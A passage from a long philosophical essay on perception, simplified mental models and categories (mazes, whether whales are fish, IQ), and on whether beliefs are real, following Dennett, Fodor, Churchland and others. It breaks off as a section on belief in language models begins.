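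Dalla Riva has since answered this mathematically by considering a creature that uses one fixed set of perceptions to estimate payoffs for many tasks. If enough perceptions are available, the best set merges two states of the world only when they have the same payoff in every task. For example, pools at 30 and 70 can look the same to a frog that only lays eggs, but not to one that also feeds. Adding a task never reduces the number of states the creature needs to distinguish. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task.

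Dalla Riva's simulations show that selection for these distinctions can be weak. He gave populations enough perceptions to distinguish all 11 states. When the tasks treated every pair of states very differently, about 65% of the creatures evolved to distinguish all 11. When some states were nearly equivalent for every task, almost none did, because confusing those states reduced fitness so little that mutations kept reintroducing the confusion.

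Dalla Riva also repeats an objection by the psychologist Barton Anderson, which applies even to a creature with only one need. Animals often have to correct a problem as well as choose between options. A bather who could feel only comfort and discomfort would know that something was wrong with the water, but not which tap to turn. She also has to feel whether the water is too hot or too cold, even when both are equally unpleasant.

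### Using evolution to argue against perception

Biologists developed the theory of evolution by looking at organisms, fossils and, later, genes. If these are only icons, it is unclear why Hoffman should trust the theory. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, lists self-refutation among the most serious problems with Hoffman's view. Bagwell made the same objection in 2023, and *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories* responds to it.

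Hoffman answers that every scientific theory is provisional and will give way to a deeper one. He can therefore assume the theory of evolution, in the precise form evolutionary game theory gives it, and work out what it implies. This is a fair way to argue against people who believe in evolution and think it makes perception accurate. If the theory implied that perception is unreliable, they would have to give up one of those beliefs.

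Hoffman's evolutionary argument is a weaker basis for claiming that perception does hide reality than for claiming that it could. The stronger claim requires the theory of evolution to be at least roughly true of something. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but it still includes planets and explains why Newton's predictions work. If a deeper theory similarly explained the success of evolutionary biology, it would probably include things that behave much like organisms and their food, and people's perceptions of those things would then be roughly right. If it included nothing of the kind, Hoffman would have to explain why we can learn anything about how human perception arose from simulations of creatures competing for resources.

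The objection still seems weaker than the others. At most, it shows that nobody could use evolution as evidence for Hoffman's theory, which could be true anyway.

### Missing information and mistakes

Hoffman is right that selection influences which features of the world animals perceive, such as the ultraviolet patterns that guide bees to nectar. An animal may also do better by perceiving less. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) works through every way of grouping four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. A creature that has to identify the first digit will always be right if it can tell 00 and 01 from 10 and 11, which takes one bit of information. If it instead confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states, it has 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75% of the time.

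The second creature does worse because it has the wrong information, and having more than one bit does it no harm. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared each grouping with every grouping that kept all its distinctions and added more. Across three tasks, the finer grouping did better in 90 comparisons and equally well in the other 45, since a creature can ignore a distinction it doesn't need. Perceiving less is an advantage only if making distinctions uses time, energy or some other resource. For a frog that only lays eggs, four colours in order of salinity are no better than the best two, so the two-colour frog does better if extra colours use any energy. Mark, Marion and Hoffman similarly argued in 2010 that an interface saves time and energy by hiding detail.

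None of this requires an animal to perceive anything falsely, though evolution can also favour mistakes. A contributor to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that is more likely to survive because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. The contributor also cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases in which systematic errors in human spatial vision make it easier to tell things apart. These are better evidence of false perception than the frog's two colours. But Peacocke's animal is wrong by ten feet only if the predator really is 30 feet away, so examples like this can't show that distance itself is just part of the desktop.

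## Choosing what to leave out: routes through a maze and the classing of dolphins

People can change how they simplify a situation from one minute to the next, whereas a frog can't change the colours it sees. A driver crossing a city may think only about the main roads, then start to notice side streets when she wants to park. Which simplification she should use seems to depend on her goal. Psychologists have tested this idea by asking people to find their way through mazes. Bloggers and philosophers have debated how far it applies to categories by arguing over whether whales and dolphins are fish.

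### The value of a simplified maze

Traditional theories of planning assume that people have a complete description of a problem and save effort by considering only some sequences of moves. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people also simplify the description. For example, a chess player may think about a few pieces and ignore the rest of the board.

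In their model, someone planning a route chooses which obstacles to consider and works out the best route as if there were no others. She then has to follow that plan in the real maze. The value of a simplification c is

value(c) = U(plan based on c) − |c|,

where U measures how well the plan works in the real maze and |c| is the number of obstacles considered. Every step costs one point, so the best simplification is the one with the smallest total of steps and obstacles.

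Suppose a maze has three obstacles, A, B and C.

| Obstacles considered | Steps taken | Cost of considering them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| A and B | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| A | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| None | 19 | 0 | 19 |

A planner who considers only A walks into B and loses three steps going around it. C is far from any sensible route, so considering it saves no steps. If the remaining combinations do worse, the best simplification includes A and B but not C. This simplification is slightly false, because a planner who leaves out C treats its squares as open, but the error does no harm because her route never crosses them.

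The best simplification depends on how much effort thinking takes. If considering each obstacle adds 4 points, the totals are 22, 18, 17 and 19, and the lowest comes from considering only A. At 7 points each, it is best to consider none and accept the detours. The maze contains all three obstacles in both cases.

### What people noticed in the mazes

Ho and colleagues had 161 people each move a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Every maze had the same black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles in new positions, all visible from the start. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that, according to the model, a planner should consider.

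To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they passed, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best route, such as one that blocked a tempting shortcut. In one experiment with these mazes, 78 people saw the obstacles only until they started to move. They were then shown two possible positions for an obstacle and chose which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both how accurate their answers were and how confident they felt.

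Two other groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group of 88 people looked at the mazes for as long as the planners did, but did an unrelated task. Another 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along routes that earlier participants had taken. After the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered, the model still helped explain what the planners remembered. In another version, participants had to point at an obstacle with the mouse to see it. They were more likely to look at the obstacles that the model included, and looked at them for longer.

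People may instead consider the whole maze and remember some obstacles better only because they came across them while searching for a route. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten alternative predictors, several of them based on such searches. They combined all the predictors to explain each of nine sets of measurements, then removed them one at a time. In every set, removing their own model's predictions worsened the fit the most or second most.

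These results support the claim that people tend to notice what an ideal planner would consider. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that people balance simplicity and usefulness "optimally". To find the best simplification, the researchers' program solved each maze 128 times, once for every selection of the seven obstacles. A person would save no effort by doing this mentally, since it includes solving the full maze. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good simplifications without such a search.

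Later experiments suggest that people don't always find the best simplification. In 2023 Mark Ho, Jonathan Cohen and Thomas Griffiths reported that people avoid the effort of switching between simplifications, which can leave them using one that no longer suits the problem. In 2025 Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming found that the layout of a maze also affects how people simplify it, because they attend to regions of space and can't pick out scattered obstacles as easily as ones that are close together.

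### Treating two rooms as one

Another way to simplify is to treat several situations as the same. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, researchers call this state abstraction. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared several rules for deciding which states a program can merge. One rule lets it merge two states if the same action is best in both and the program can expect the same total reward from then on.

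Imagine a robot in a building with two storerooms, one to the north and one to the south, that open onto the same hall. From either room, the best way to the exit is to go into the hall, and the whole trip takes three steps. If the robot loses one point per step, the value of both rooms is −3. The robot can therefore treat them as a single state, "storeroom", and still get out as quickly.

Suppose its owner now sends it to a fuse box in the north storeroom. If the robot is already there, it doesn't need to move, and the value is 0. If it is in the south storeroom, it has to go into the hall and through the other door, so the value is −2. A robot that knows only that it is in a storeroom can't tell whether it has arrived.

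A stricter rule wouldn't have prevented this. It merges two states only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. The two storerooms pass this test as long as the exit is the only goal. The maze planner has the same problem if someone moves her goal behind obstacle C. As with the frog that also had to eat, having several goals is a reason to keep more distinctions. But the second storeroom existed before the new goal gave the robot a reason to tell it from the first.

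### King Solomon's ministries

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to categories in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014). He imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned creatures that swim in the sea, and *behemah* covers creatures that walk on land. Solomon wants to know which of his ministries should be in charge of whale oil, and the whale's genes and tiny hairs won't help him decide. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and has people who work on ships, while the Ministry of Behemah has hunters on horseback.

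Alexander accepts that many statements about whales are true or false. For instance, it is false that whales are as closely related to herring and salmon as herring and salmon are to each other. But if people agree about a whale's fins, hair and ancestry, he thinks there is no further fact about whether it is a fish. He compares categories to national borders. When he wrote, Turkey held a tiny plot of land inside Syria because it contained the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks. That made the border odd but not mistaken. Similarly, a category "fish" of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, because it would serve no purpose, but it would not be false.

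Alexander mainly wanted to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, partly on the ground that this could save lives. His critic Zack Davis explains in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* that disagreement about this subject led him to write about categories. Much of their dispute, however, concerns the general claim that no category boundary can be factually wrong, and we can judge that claim from the animal examples.

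### Clusters of features

Davis built on the work of the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had insisted in 2008 that dolphins don't belong on a list of fish. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Yudkowsky pictures every bird as a point in a space with a dimension for each feature. Robins and sparrows lie close together at the centre of a cluster, and penguins and ostriches lie further out. In his view, the cluster comes first and people form the category "bird" after observing it. The category is useful because the features go together, so someone who sees feathers and a beak can guess that the animal lays eggs.

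In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Davis argues that a category is wrong if it fails to capture any such structure. Suppose half of a group of things have three measurements close to 1, 2 and 3, and the other half have measurements close to 2, 4 and 6. Someone who finds that the first measurement is 2 can predict that the others are about 4 and 6. If she puts everything in one category and predicts from that category alone, her best guesses are the averages, 3 and 4.5, which fit neither half. She could call everything by one name and still predict 4 and 6, but only if she still distinguished the two halves in her head.

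A dolphin belongs to two clusters, which give different predictions:

| Question about dolphins | Guess from "sea creature" | Guess from "mammal" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you hunt one from a boat? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do they have fins? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do they lay eggs? | Yes | No | No |
| Are they warm-blooded? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do they feed their young on milk? | No | Yes | Yes |

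Solomon needs only the first row, so *dag* is the better category for him. Davis agrees that ancient sailors had good reason to group dolphins with salmon and sharks. In a summary of *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, he says that people's interests determine what they want to predict, but the data determine which categories predict it well. This is close to Alexander's view of whales, but he and Davis disagree about whether people should also move a boundary for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as sparing someone distress.

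### Why ancestry predicts so much

Counting similarities can't show that a dolphin is more like a cow than like a salmon. There are eight possible groups of these three animals, if we include the group of all three and the group of none. A dolphin and a cow are either both in or both out of exactly four of them, and so are a dolphin and a salmon. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that, for any number of things, every pair is equally similar if every possible grouping counts as a property. We therefore need a reason to give some properties more weight before we can say that some things are more alike than others.

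A person's purposes can provide that reason, and in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis argues that causes can too. An animal's genes affect nearly all its features, including those nobody has examined yet, so someone who counts the bones of one dolphin can be fairly sure that others of its species have the same number. Living in water explains a dolphin's fins and streamlined body, but not its warm blood or milk. Davis thinks "sea creature" is a good term when only features like fins and body shape matter, but he expects it to fail for most other questions.

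However, ancestry alone doesn't separate dolphins from fish. According to *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Soares, who ran an AI research institute, pointed out in 2021 that mammals are also fish if people define "fish" by descent. A salmon is more closely related to a dolphin than to a shark, so any complete branch of the family tree that includes salmon and sharks also includes dolphins, cows and people.

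Davis replies in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* that he never proposed to define animals by descent alone. People usefully talk about monkeys without including apes, and about reptiles without including birds, because apes and birds have changed in important ways, and they can leave land animals out of "fish" for the same reason. He adds that Aristotle distinguished whales and dolphins from fish more than two thousand years before anyone understood evolution. This seems a good answer to Soares. It also shows that the boundary of "fish" depends partly on which changes people consider important, as Alexander would expect.

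### Inflated job titles

Davis uses job titles to show what people lose when they change a category for other reasons. Suppose a third of jobs are well paid and have impressive titles, and the rest are badly paid and have modest titles. An applicant who knows the title then knows the pay. In information theory terms, the title carries 0.918 bits of information about the pay, enough to remove all the uncertainty. Now suppose companies give impressive titles to half the badly paid workers to please them. A job with an impressive title then has only an even chance of being well paid, and titles carry just 0.25 bits.

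The promotions may please the workers at first, but an impressive title is pleasing mainly because it usually comes with good pay. If enough companies hand out such titles, the titles will probably stop impressing anyone.

In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Davis compares this to lying. A speaker who adopts a category that misclassifies one thing in ten conveys the same information as one who keeps the accurate category and lies about one thing in ten. A reader objected that if the speaker announces the new category, listeners can allow for it, so nobody is deceived. That seems right, since an applicant who knows that half of all impressive job titles go with poor pay won't be misled by one. But she still can't tell from the title which jobs are well paid, so the new category gives listeners less information even when the speaker is honest about it.

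Sometimes what a category leaves out hardly matters. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a charge on fish oil also applied to whale oil, and found that it did. Merchants and officials needed to know which barrels the charge covered, and either verdict would have settled that. They didn't need the word "fish" to predict whether whales lay eggs.

### Several good classifications

The philosopher John Dupré mentions the court case in a note to *Are Whales Fish?*, an essay arguing that science can't settle the question. He points out that "fish" is not really a scientific term. Dictionaries say that fish are cold-blooded and have gills, but some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen from water through its gills. "Whale" isn't a scientific term either. Most people exclude dolphins because they are too small,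 although the other toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales.

Dupré thinks that whales used to be fish and no longer are, because the everyday meaning of "fish" has changed and nearly all educated speakers now refuse to call whales fish. He thinks people changed it for a bad reason, the belief that scientists had discovered what fish are. People could instead have taught children that whales are "mammalian fish". Children would then have learned to expect whales to have warm blood and produce milk, and also that "fish" is a loose everyday word for animals that live in water.

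Dupré's wider view, pluralism about kinds, is that there are several legitimate ways to classify the same things. Onions may not form a group that matters to biologists, but facts about certain plants make them good for flavouring stews. He says that everyday kinds like this serve different purposes from scientific ones but may be "just as objectively real".

Biologists also classify the same animals in different ways. In *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, Taylor (2019) describes bears on three Alaskan islands that descend from female polar bears and male brown bears and can breed with both. If a species is a population whose members can interbreed, the island bears, polar bears and brown bears all belong to one species. If a species is a group adapted to a particular way of life, the island bears belong with brown bears but not with polar bears. The first grouping helps explain how the island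 bears came to have both brown fur and some DNA typical of polar bears. The second helps explain how features such as white fur suit animals to their surroundings.

Critics worry that pluralists have to accept every classification. Taylor offers two tests for excluding some. A system fails the first if it doesn't achieve its own purpose, as astrology doesn't when used to predict people's lives, and it fails the second if a rival serves the same purpose better. Taylor concludes that "fish" is not a good category in biology or everyday life, so it is a mistake to argue about whether whales belong in it. That seems too strict for a cook or an angler, who may not need a category with a precise boundary. But the tests do show how someone can accept many classifications without accepting all of them.

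### Using a concept and believing in what it names

The argument about dolphins conflates whether it is rational to use a concept with whether the thing it names exists. In the maze, it is rational to leave obstacle C out of the plan, yet C exists, and a participant who ignored it could still see it on the screen. It can also be rational to plan around something that doesn't exist. If a level crossing is usually closed when a driver goes to work, she may plan her journey as if it were permanently closed, which saves her effort and seldom makes the journey longer.

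With categories, we also have to ask what existence means. Nobody in the dispute doubts that whales exist. If *dag* means finned creatures that swim in the sea, then *dag* exist and whales are among them. Fish also exist if "fish" means sea creatures that breathe through gills, but whales are not among them. Solomon and the time traveller can therefore both be right. The question "Are whales fish?" has no answer until we know which category the speaker means, and then the answer depends on facts about whales.

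Davis cares about a further question, which is whether a category's members have anything in common beyond what it takes to belong. This is close to asking whether the category is projectible, meaning that we can generalize from some members to others. Someone who learns that sea creatures tend to be streamlined can expect the next one to be streamlined too. With Alexander's absurd category, she can't infer anything about asteroids from what she learns about herring and dragonflies. All the members exist, but they share no further pattern, and anyone who expected one would be factually wrong, whatever her purposes.

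Alexander is therefore right that purposes help determine which categories are worth using, but he goes too far in saying that categories can't be mistaken. People usually expect members of a category to be alike in further ways, and Davis is right that facts about the world determine whether they are. But Davis makes the opposite mistake when he calls the sailors' category "wrong" because biologists have found a better one. "Sea creature" predicts less than "mammal", but it still captures a real pattern.

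Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, argues that we should judge mental models by whether they are adequate for a purpose, not by whether they refer accurately to things in the world. This fits the maze planner well, since nobody would call her plan defective for leaving out C. But the question of existence still matters, because whether her plan is adequate depends on what happens when she follows it in the real maze. Considering only A is inadequate because B is there, and she will walk into it whether or not her model includes it.

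## Beliefs and desires

People routinely explain and predict what others do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. For example, knowing which obstacles someone has noticed in a maze and where she wants to end up helps us predict which way she will go. Dennett introduced his dots and gliders to help decide whether such beliefs and desires are real.

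Dennett gives the example of a woman who has a brick thrown at her. Anyone can predict that she will duck, because she sees the brick, believes it is about to hit her, and doesn't want to be hurt. To predict this from physics, one would have to trace the light from the brick to her eye and the chemical signals from her optic nerve to the nerves that move her muscles. He thinks this will never be practical. The everyday prediction is also easy to adjust to new facts. If she knows the brick is foam rubber, or she is a stuntwoman whose job is to be hit, she may stand still.

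Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. In the physical stance, we rely only on the laws of physics. This is the most reliable method but usually takes far too much calculation. The intentional stance is quick, though it often only narrows the possibilities. Dennett says that in chess it usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves, which leaves about three candidates when a player has 30 legal moves.

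### Five views of belief

Dennett compares his view with those of the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Donald Davidson, Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland. None of them denies that folk psychology seems to work, but they disagree about why.

Fodor thought that beliefs are sentences in the brain, written in a "language of thought". On this view, behaviour is a blurred picture of a tidy process, like the output of Dennett's program, which printed perfect bars and then added wrong dots. One piece of evidence Fodor offered is that anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann, as we would expect if thoughts have reusable parts. Neuroscientists could support him more directly by finding these parts. For example, they might find a structure that is active in all of someone's thoughts about milk, and show that altering it changes all those thoughts in the same way.

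Dennett and Churchland think that beliefs may seem more like sentences than they are because people have to put them into words. To illustrate this, Dennett printed dots that thinned out gradually on either side of five centres. His program then repeatedly chose three dots in a column and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges from a pattern that had none. Similarly, a woman may have many conflicting feelings about her job, but will probably say yes or no if someone asks whether she likes it. The edges of the bars made this way are more often slightly out of place than those in the original bar code. If Dennett and Churchland are right, we should likewise find many people whose behaviour doesn't quite fit any sentence, such as a man who says that lifts are safe but always takes the stairs.

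Churchland concluded that there are no beliefs. He admired folk psychology as an intellectual achievement, but argued in 1981 that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or memory. He expected neuroscientists to replace it with something better. The best evidence for his view would be a neuroscientific description that predicted people's behaviour much more accurately and was still practical to use. Dennett replies that predicting more in principle isn't enough, because a description of every nerve cell would be as cumbersome as a list of all 900 dots. That is a good reason to expect people to keep talking about beliefs. But people found caloric useful too, and Churchland could say that beliefs are equally unreal.

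Rorty held that the pattern folk psychology finds in behaviour exists only for the people who see it. Dennett suggests that Rorty might explain the success of folk psychology by saying that its users encourage each other, as astrologers do. This view would gain support if predictions about people succeeded only when the judges shared the predictor's outlook. But if a friend says in March that she will meet you at Lisbon airport at noon on 3 June, and she does, a stranger with a camera could confirm that you were right to expect her. Dennett also points out that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology, although people have got rich by selling it.

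Davidson thought that beliefs are real and that reporting them is like taking a measurement. Two people can describe someone's beliefs differently without disagreeing about any fact, just as 0°C and 32°F are the same temperature. This view would gain support if good interpretations of the same person were always equivalent in this way. Dennett similarly compares belief reports to measurements of a complicated set of tendencies in the brain and body. His view requires only that such reports predict people's behavior reliably with reasonable effort, whatever scientists find in the brain. But he thinks two good interpretations of one person could make different predictions.

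### Whether the inside of the head matters

Whether beliefs are like caloric depends on what a belief is supposed to be. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* argues that believing plaid dungarees are hideous is just being disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, and so on. He calls this view superficialism because belief depends on what a person does, thinks and feels, and not on how her brain produces them.

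He asks us to imagine an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, feels what we would feel, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If we insisted that it only "schmelieves" this, we would soon want a third word for what it has in common with us. That word would be the most useful, because we seldom know what is going on inside the people we meet. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert means being outgoing, whatever kind of brain causes it.

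Some philosophers object that a scientific account should describe the structures underlying belief. Schwitzgebel replies that this would be an account of humans or mammals, not of belief in general. Wallace thinks that scientists do need to understand these structures to explain why the intentional stance works, and why it may fail after brain damage or when someone takes LSD. But he treats whether each belief matches a particular structure as a further question. He argues that beliefs exist either way, in the same sense that fluids do.

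This seems a good answer to the comparison with caloric. Caloric theory needed a substance that doesn't exist, but if a belief is a pattern of tendencies, the lack of sentences in the brain doesn't show that the pattern is missing. Wallace's comparison with fluids, which he offers only tentatively, is less secure because nobody has derived folk psychology from the behaviour of nerve cells.

### Ella

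Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones, who earlier bet on dots, are now trying to predict what a woman called Ella will do. They describe her beliefs and desires in broadly similar ways, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Suppose that they have each made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her, including this one, with these results:

| Outcome | Predictions |
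|---|---|
| Both right | 900 |
| Both wrong | 40 |
| Only Brown right | 30 |
| Only Jones right | 30 |

Each man is right 930 times. If Ella does kill herself, Jones appears to have misunderstood her badly, but he can treat this as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

Dennett supposes that neither Brown nor Jones is more reliable on particular subjects, such as Ella's moods or her meals, so nobody can combine their views into a better one by choosing between them subject by subject. It is still worth listening to both men. When they agree, they are right 96% of the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the disagreement about suicide is like the others, a friend of Ella's should take the danger very seriously, even if she thinks Jones understands Ella better.

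Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which man describes Ella's real beliefs. Both have found real patterns, and people can choose between them on practical grounds. Not every interpretation is acceptable, though. If someone can defend his view only by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, he is wrong.

A realist can reply that the equal scores show how much the two men know, not what Ella is like. Byrne and Hilbert similarly argued that one person may be right about which chip is pure green even if nobody can find out which person it is. For Fodor, either Ella's brain contained the intention to kill herself or it didn't. Ella may also have lain awake thinking about suicide. Schwitzgebel counts such thoughts as part of the pattern that makes up a belief, so one interpreter might describe her state of mind better than another even if both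 predict her actions equally well.

Dennett accepts that the evidence would favour Brown in the last moments before Ella pulled the trigger, but he replies that nobody could have predicted this without studying the kind of physical detail that both men had agreed to ignore. That may be true of the months before her death, but it is less convincing about her last evening. Someone who sees Ella write a farewell note and load a gun can conclude without any neuroscience that she intends to kill herself, and Jones would conclude it too. There may therefore be a fact about what she intended that evening but none about whether she was "really" suicidal in the spring.

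Dennett argues only that such a tie is possible, and an actual tie would be hard to establish. If Brown would win 52% of the disagreements in the long run, 60 disagreements would be far too few to show it, and although 10,000 would probably be enough, no one makes that many predictions about a friend.

### How a desire can cause anything

When a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee, her nerve cells fire and her leg muscles contract. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if the nerve cells fully cause her movement, her desire plays no part in causing it.

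In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Jaegwon Kim argues against the view that a desire depends on brain activity but is distinct from it. He assumes that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When a woman walks because she wants to, her nerve cells are therefore enough to move her legs. A separate desire could only be an additional cause, like a second gunman whose bullet strikes at the same moment as the first. It would be very strange if all our actions had two sufficient causes, so the desire must cause nothing, unless it is the brain activity. Kim preferred to keep beliefs and desires as causes by identifying them with whatever physical states play their causal role in a particular kind of creature.

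Dennett thinks that the conclusion that beliefs do nothing rests on too narrow an idea of causation. He gives the example of a restaurant with a sign in its window that reads "Free Lunch". Suppose an experimenter changes the sign and counts how many of every 1,000 passers-by come in:

| City | Sign | People who come in |
|---|---|---|
| New York | "Free Lunch" in blue | 80 |
| New York | "Free Lunch" in red | 80 |
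| New York | "No Lunch Today" in blue | 2 |
| Tokyo | "Free Lunch" in blue | 15 |
| Tokyo | "Free Lunch" in Japanese, in blue | 80 |

The words matter because of what people take them to mean, and the colour of the letters makes no difference. The same English words attract fewer people in Tokyo because fewer people there can read them. The way to change the size of the crowd is therefore to change what people believe about lunch. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, one thing causes another, roughly, if someone could change the second by changing the first. Beliefs about lunch therefore count as a cause of the crowd's size.

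Beliefs can pass this test when exact descriptions of the brain fail it. The 80 New Yorkers who come in don't share an exact pattern of nerve activity. If one of them had slightly different activity but still believed that lunch was free, she would still have come in. Her belief made the difference to whether she entered, while the exact activity affected only details, such as exactly when her foot crossed the doorstep.

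Dennett goes too far when he suggests that finding such a predictive pattern is enough to discover a causal power. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle doesn't cause one. But he also says that scientists can test for causal powers by manipulating one thing and seeing whether another changes. The sign passes that test, while curved impetus fails because changing the bend in a tube doesn't make a ball's path curve after the ball leaves the tube.

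Critics of the interventionist reply say that nobody can change a belief without changing the brain, so no experiment can isolate what the belief does. But nobody can change the temperature of a gas without changing how its molecules move either, and engineers still say that heating a sealed tank raises the pressure. Kim's supporters can answer that making a difference is not the same as producing an effect, and that only the nerve cells produce the movement. Even if they are right about the word "cause", we could still change what people do by changing their beliefs, which seems enough to distinguish beliefs from convenient inventions.

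### Beliefs as useful fictions

Mental fictionalists think that talk of beliefs is a useful pretence. The philosopher Adam Toon defends a version of this view in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He also edited a collection of essays on the subject, *Mental Fictionalism* (2022), with Tamás Demeter and T. Parent. On Toon's account, people talk about the mind as if it contained something like writing or speech. We might say that a man has made a mental note of an appointment, as though he had a diary in his head. He may have no such diary, but we still learn from the metaphor that he will probably turn up. Similarly, someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of Italy tells us where the town is, although Italy isn't a boot.

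The main advantage of fictionalism over eliminativism is that people can justifiably keep using folk psychology, even if neuroscientists never find anything like a sentence in the brain. Eliminativists have to explain what we should say instead. They also seem to believe that there are no beliefs, which sounds like a contradiction. A fictionalist can say, within the pretence, that eliminativists believe this. But pretending seems to be a state of mind too, so fictionalists need an account of pretence that doesn't rely on real beliefs and intentions. They might describe it as a public practice, like following the rules of a game, though it is hard to explain how anyone follows a rule without believing anything about it.

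In *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds* (2025), Devin Curry rejects fictionalism because people often really are the way others describe them. The dispute depends partly on what speakers mean. "She believes the shop is shut" can be literally true if it means only that a woman is inclined to act, think and feel in certain ways, but it may be false if it also means that she has a sentence in her head. Schwitzgebel's alien example suggests that most people aren't making claims about sentences in the head when they talk about beliefs. If so, there is little need to treat beliefs as fictions.

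### Real but not especially useful

Curry also challenges the assumption that the best description of minds determines which mental things exist. He finds this assumption in Fodor, Churchland, Davidson and, less clearly, Dennett, although they disagree about which description is best. Curry thinks a description can be worse than its rivals and still be true. "My rostral anterior cingulate cortex is awash in dopamine" may be an accurate way to express optimism, but it is seldom as helpful as "I feel like this will go well."

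His main example is IQ. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman and Alfred Binet both noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Spearman thought this showed a general mental energy. Binet developed a test to identify children who needed remedial classes, and didn't think it measured intelligence. Later psychologists dropped questions whose results didn't correlate well with the rest of the test. The remaining questions therefore correlated more strongly, but this doesn't show that the tests measure a general mental energy.

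Curry concludes that IQ tests measure a real but narrower group of abilities, mainly for solving abstract problems with a single right answer. He thinks this group doesn't help explain how the mind works, though some researchers disagree. He also thinks it is rarely the most important thing to know about someone. We learn more by comparing a comedian's quick wit with a military tactician's shrewdness than by comparing their IQs.

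IQ isn't an ideal example, because it predicts how well people do at university and at work. But Curry's argument doesn't require IQ to be useless. The same people would have been good at the same puzzles even if psychologists had never found a use for the tests. This counts against including usefulness in Dennett's Criterion, as Wallace's wording does.

Curry adds that people can change to fit the descriptions they use. IQ scores rose across generations during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. He accepts that industrial societies came to demand more abstract reasoning, but thinks the tests also contributed by teaching people to value and practise the abilities they measure. A gas, by contrast, doesn't flow differently because someone describes it as a fluid.

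Scientists may also need several ways to classify the same mental phenomena. Paul Griffiths argued that psychologists should abandon "emotion" as a scientific category because it covers several different mechanisms. He compared it to "jade", a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Hochstein replies in *Categorizing the Mental* that geologists do find "jade" useful, because both kinds form through related processes where plates of the Earth's crust converge.

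Hochstein makes a similar point about the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to store memories of facts and places. No two hippocampi are exactly alike, so a neuroscientist who studies differences between individuals may find many mechanisms for storing memories where one who compares species finds only one. Hochstein argues only that psychologists shouldn't drop a category just because it doesn't fit one preferred scheme. He doesn't claim that every category is useful, or even that psychologists should keep "emotion". As with whales, the category a scientist needs depends on her question, but whether her findings about one hippocampus hold for the next does not.

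Chirimuuta argues in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that the brain is so complicated that neuroscientists can understand it only by simplifying it, and that they risk mistaking their simplifications for the brain itself. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, for example, used simple reflexes to explain how the nervous system works. But in 1906 he called the simple reflex a "convenient, if not a probable, fiction", because all parts of the nervous system are connected. Chirimuuta urges similar caution about describing the brain as a computer.

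Churchland hoped that neuroscientists would replace folk psychology with a more accurate description. They may well do so for some purposes, but if Chirimuuta is right, their description will also be simplified. That would weaken the case for eliminativism, because we would need a better reason to reject beliefs than that folk psychology leaves things out or gets things wrong.

### Whether language models have beliefs

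Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers fit together as if they came from a single belief. They used 500 cases for each of three problems: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked the model 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision.

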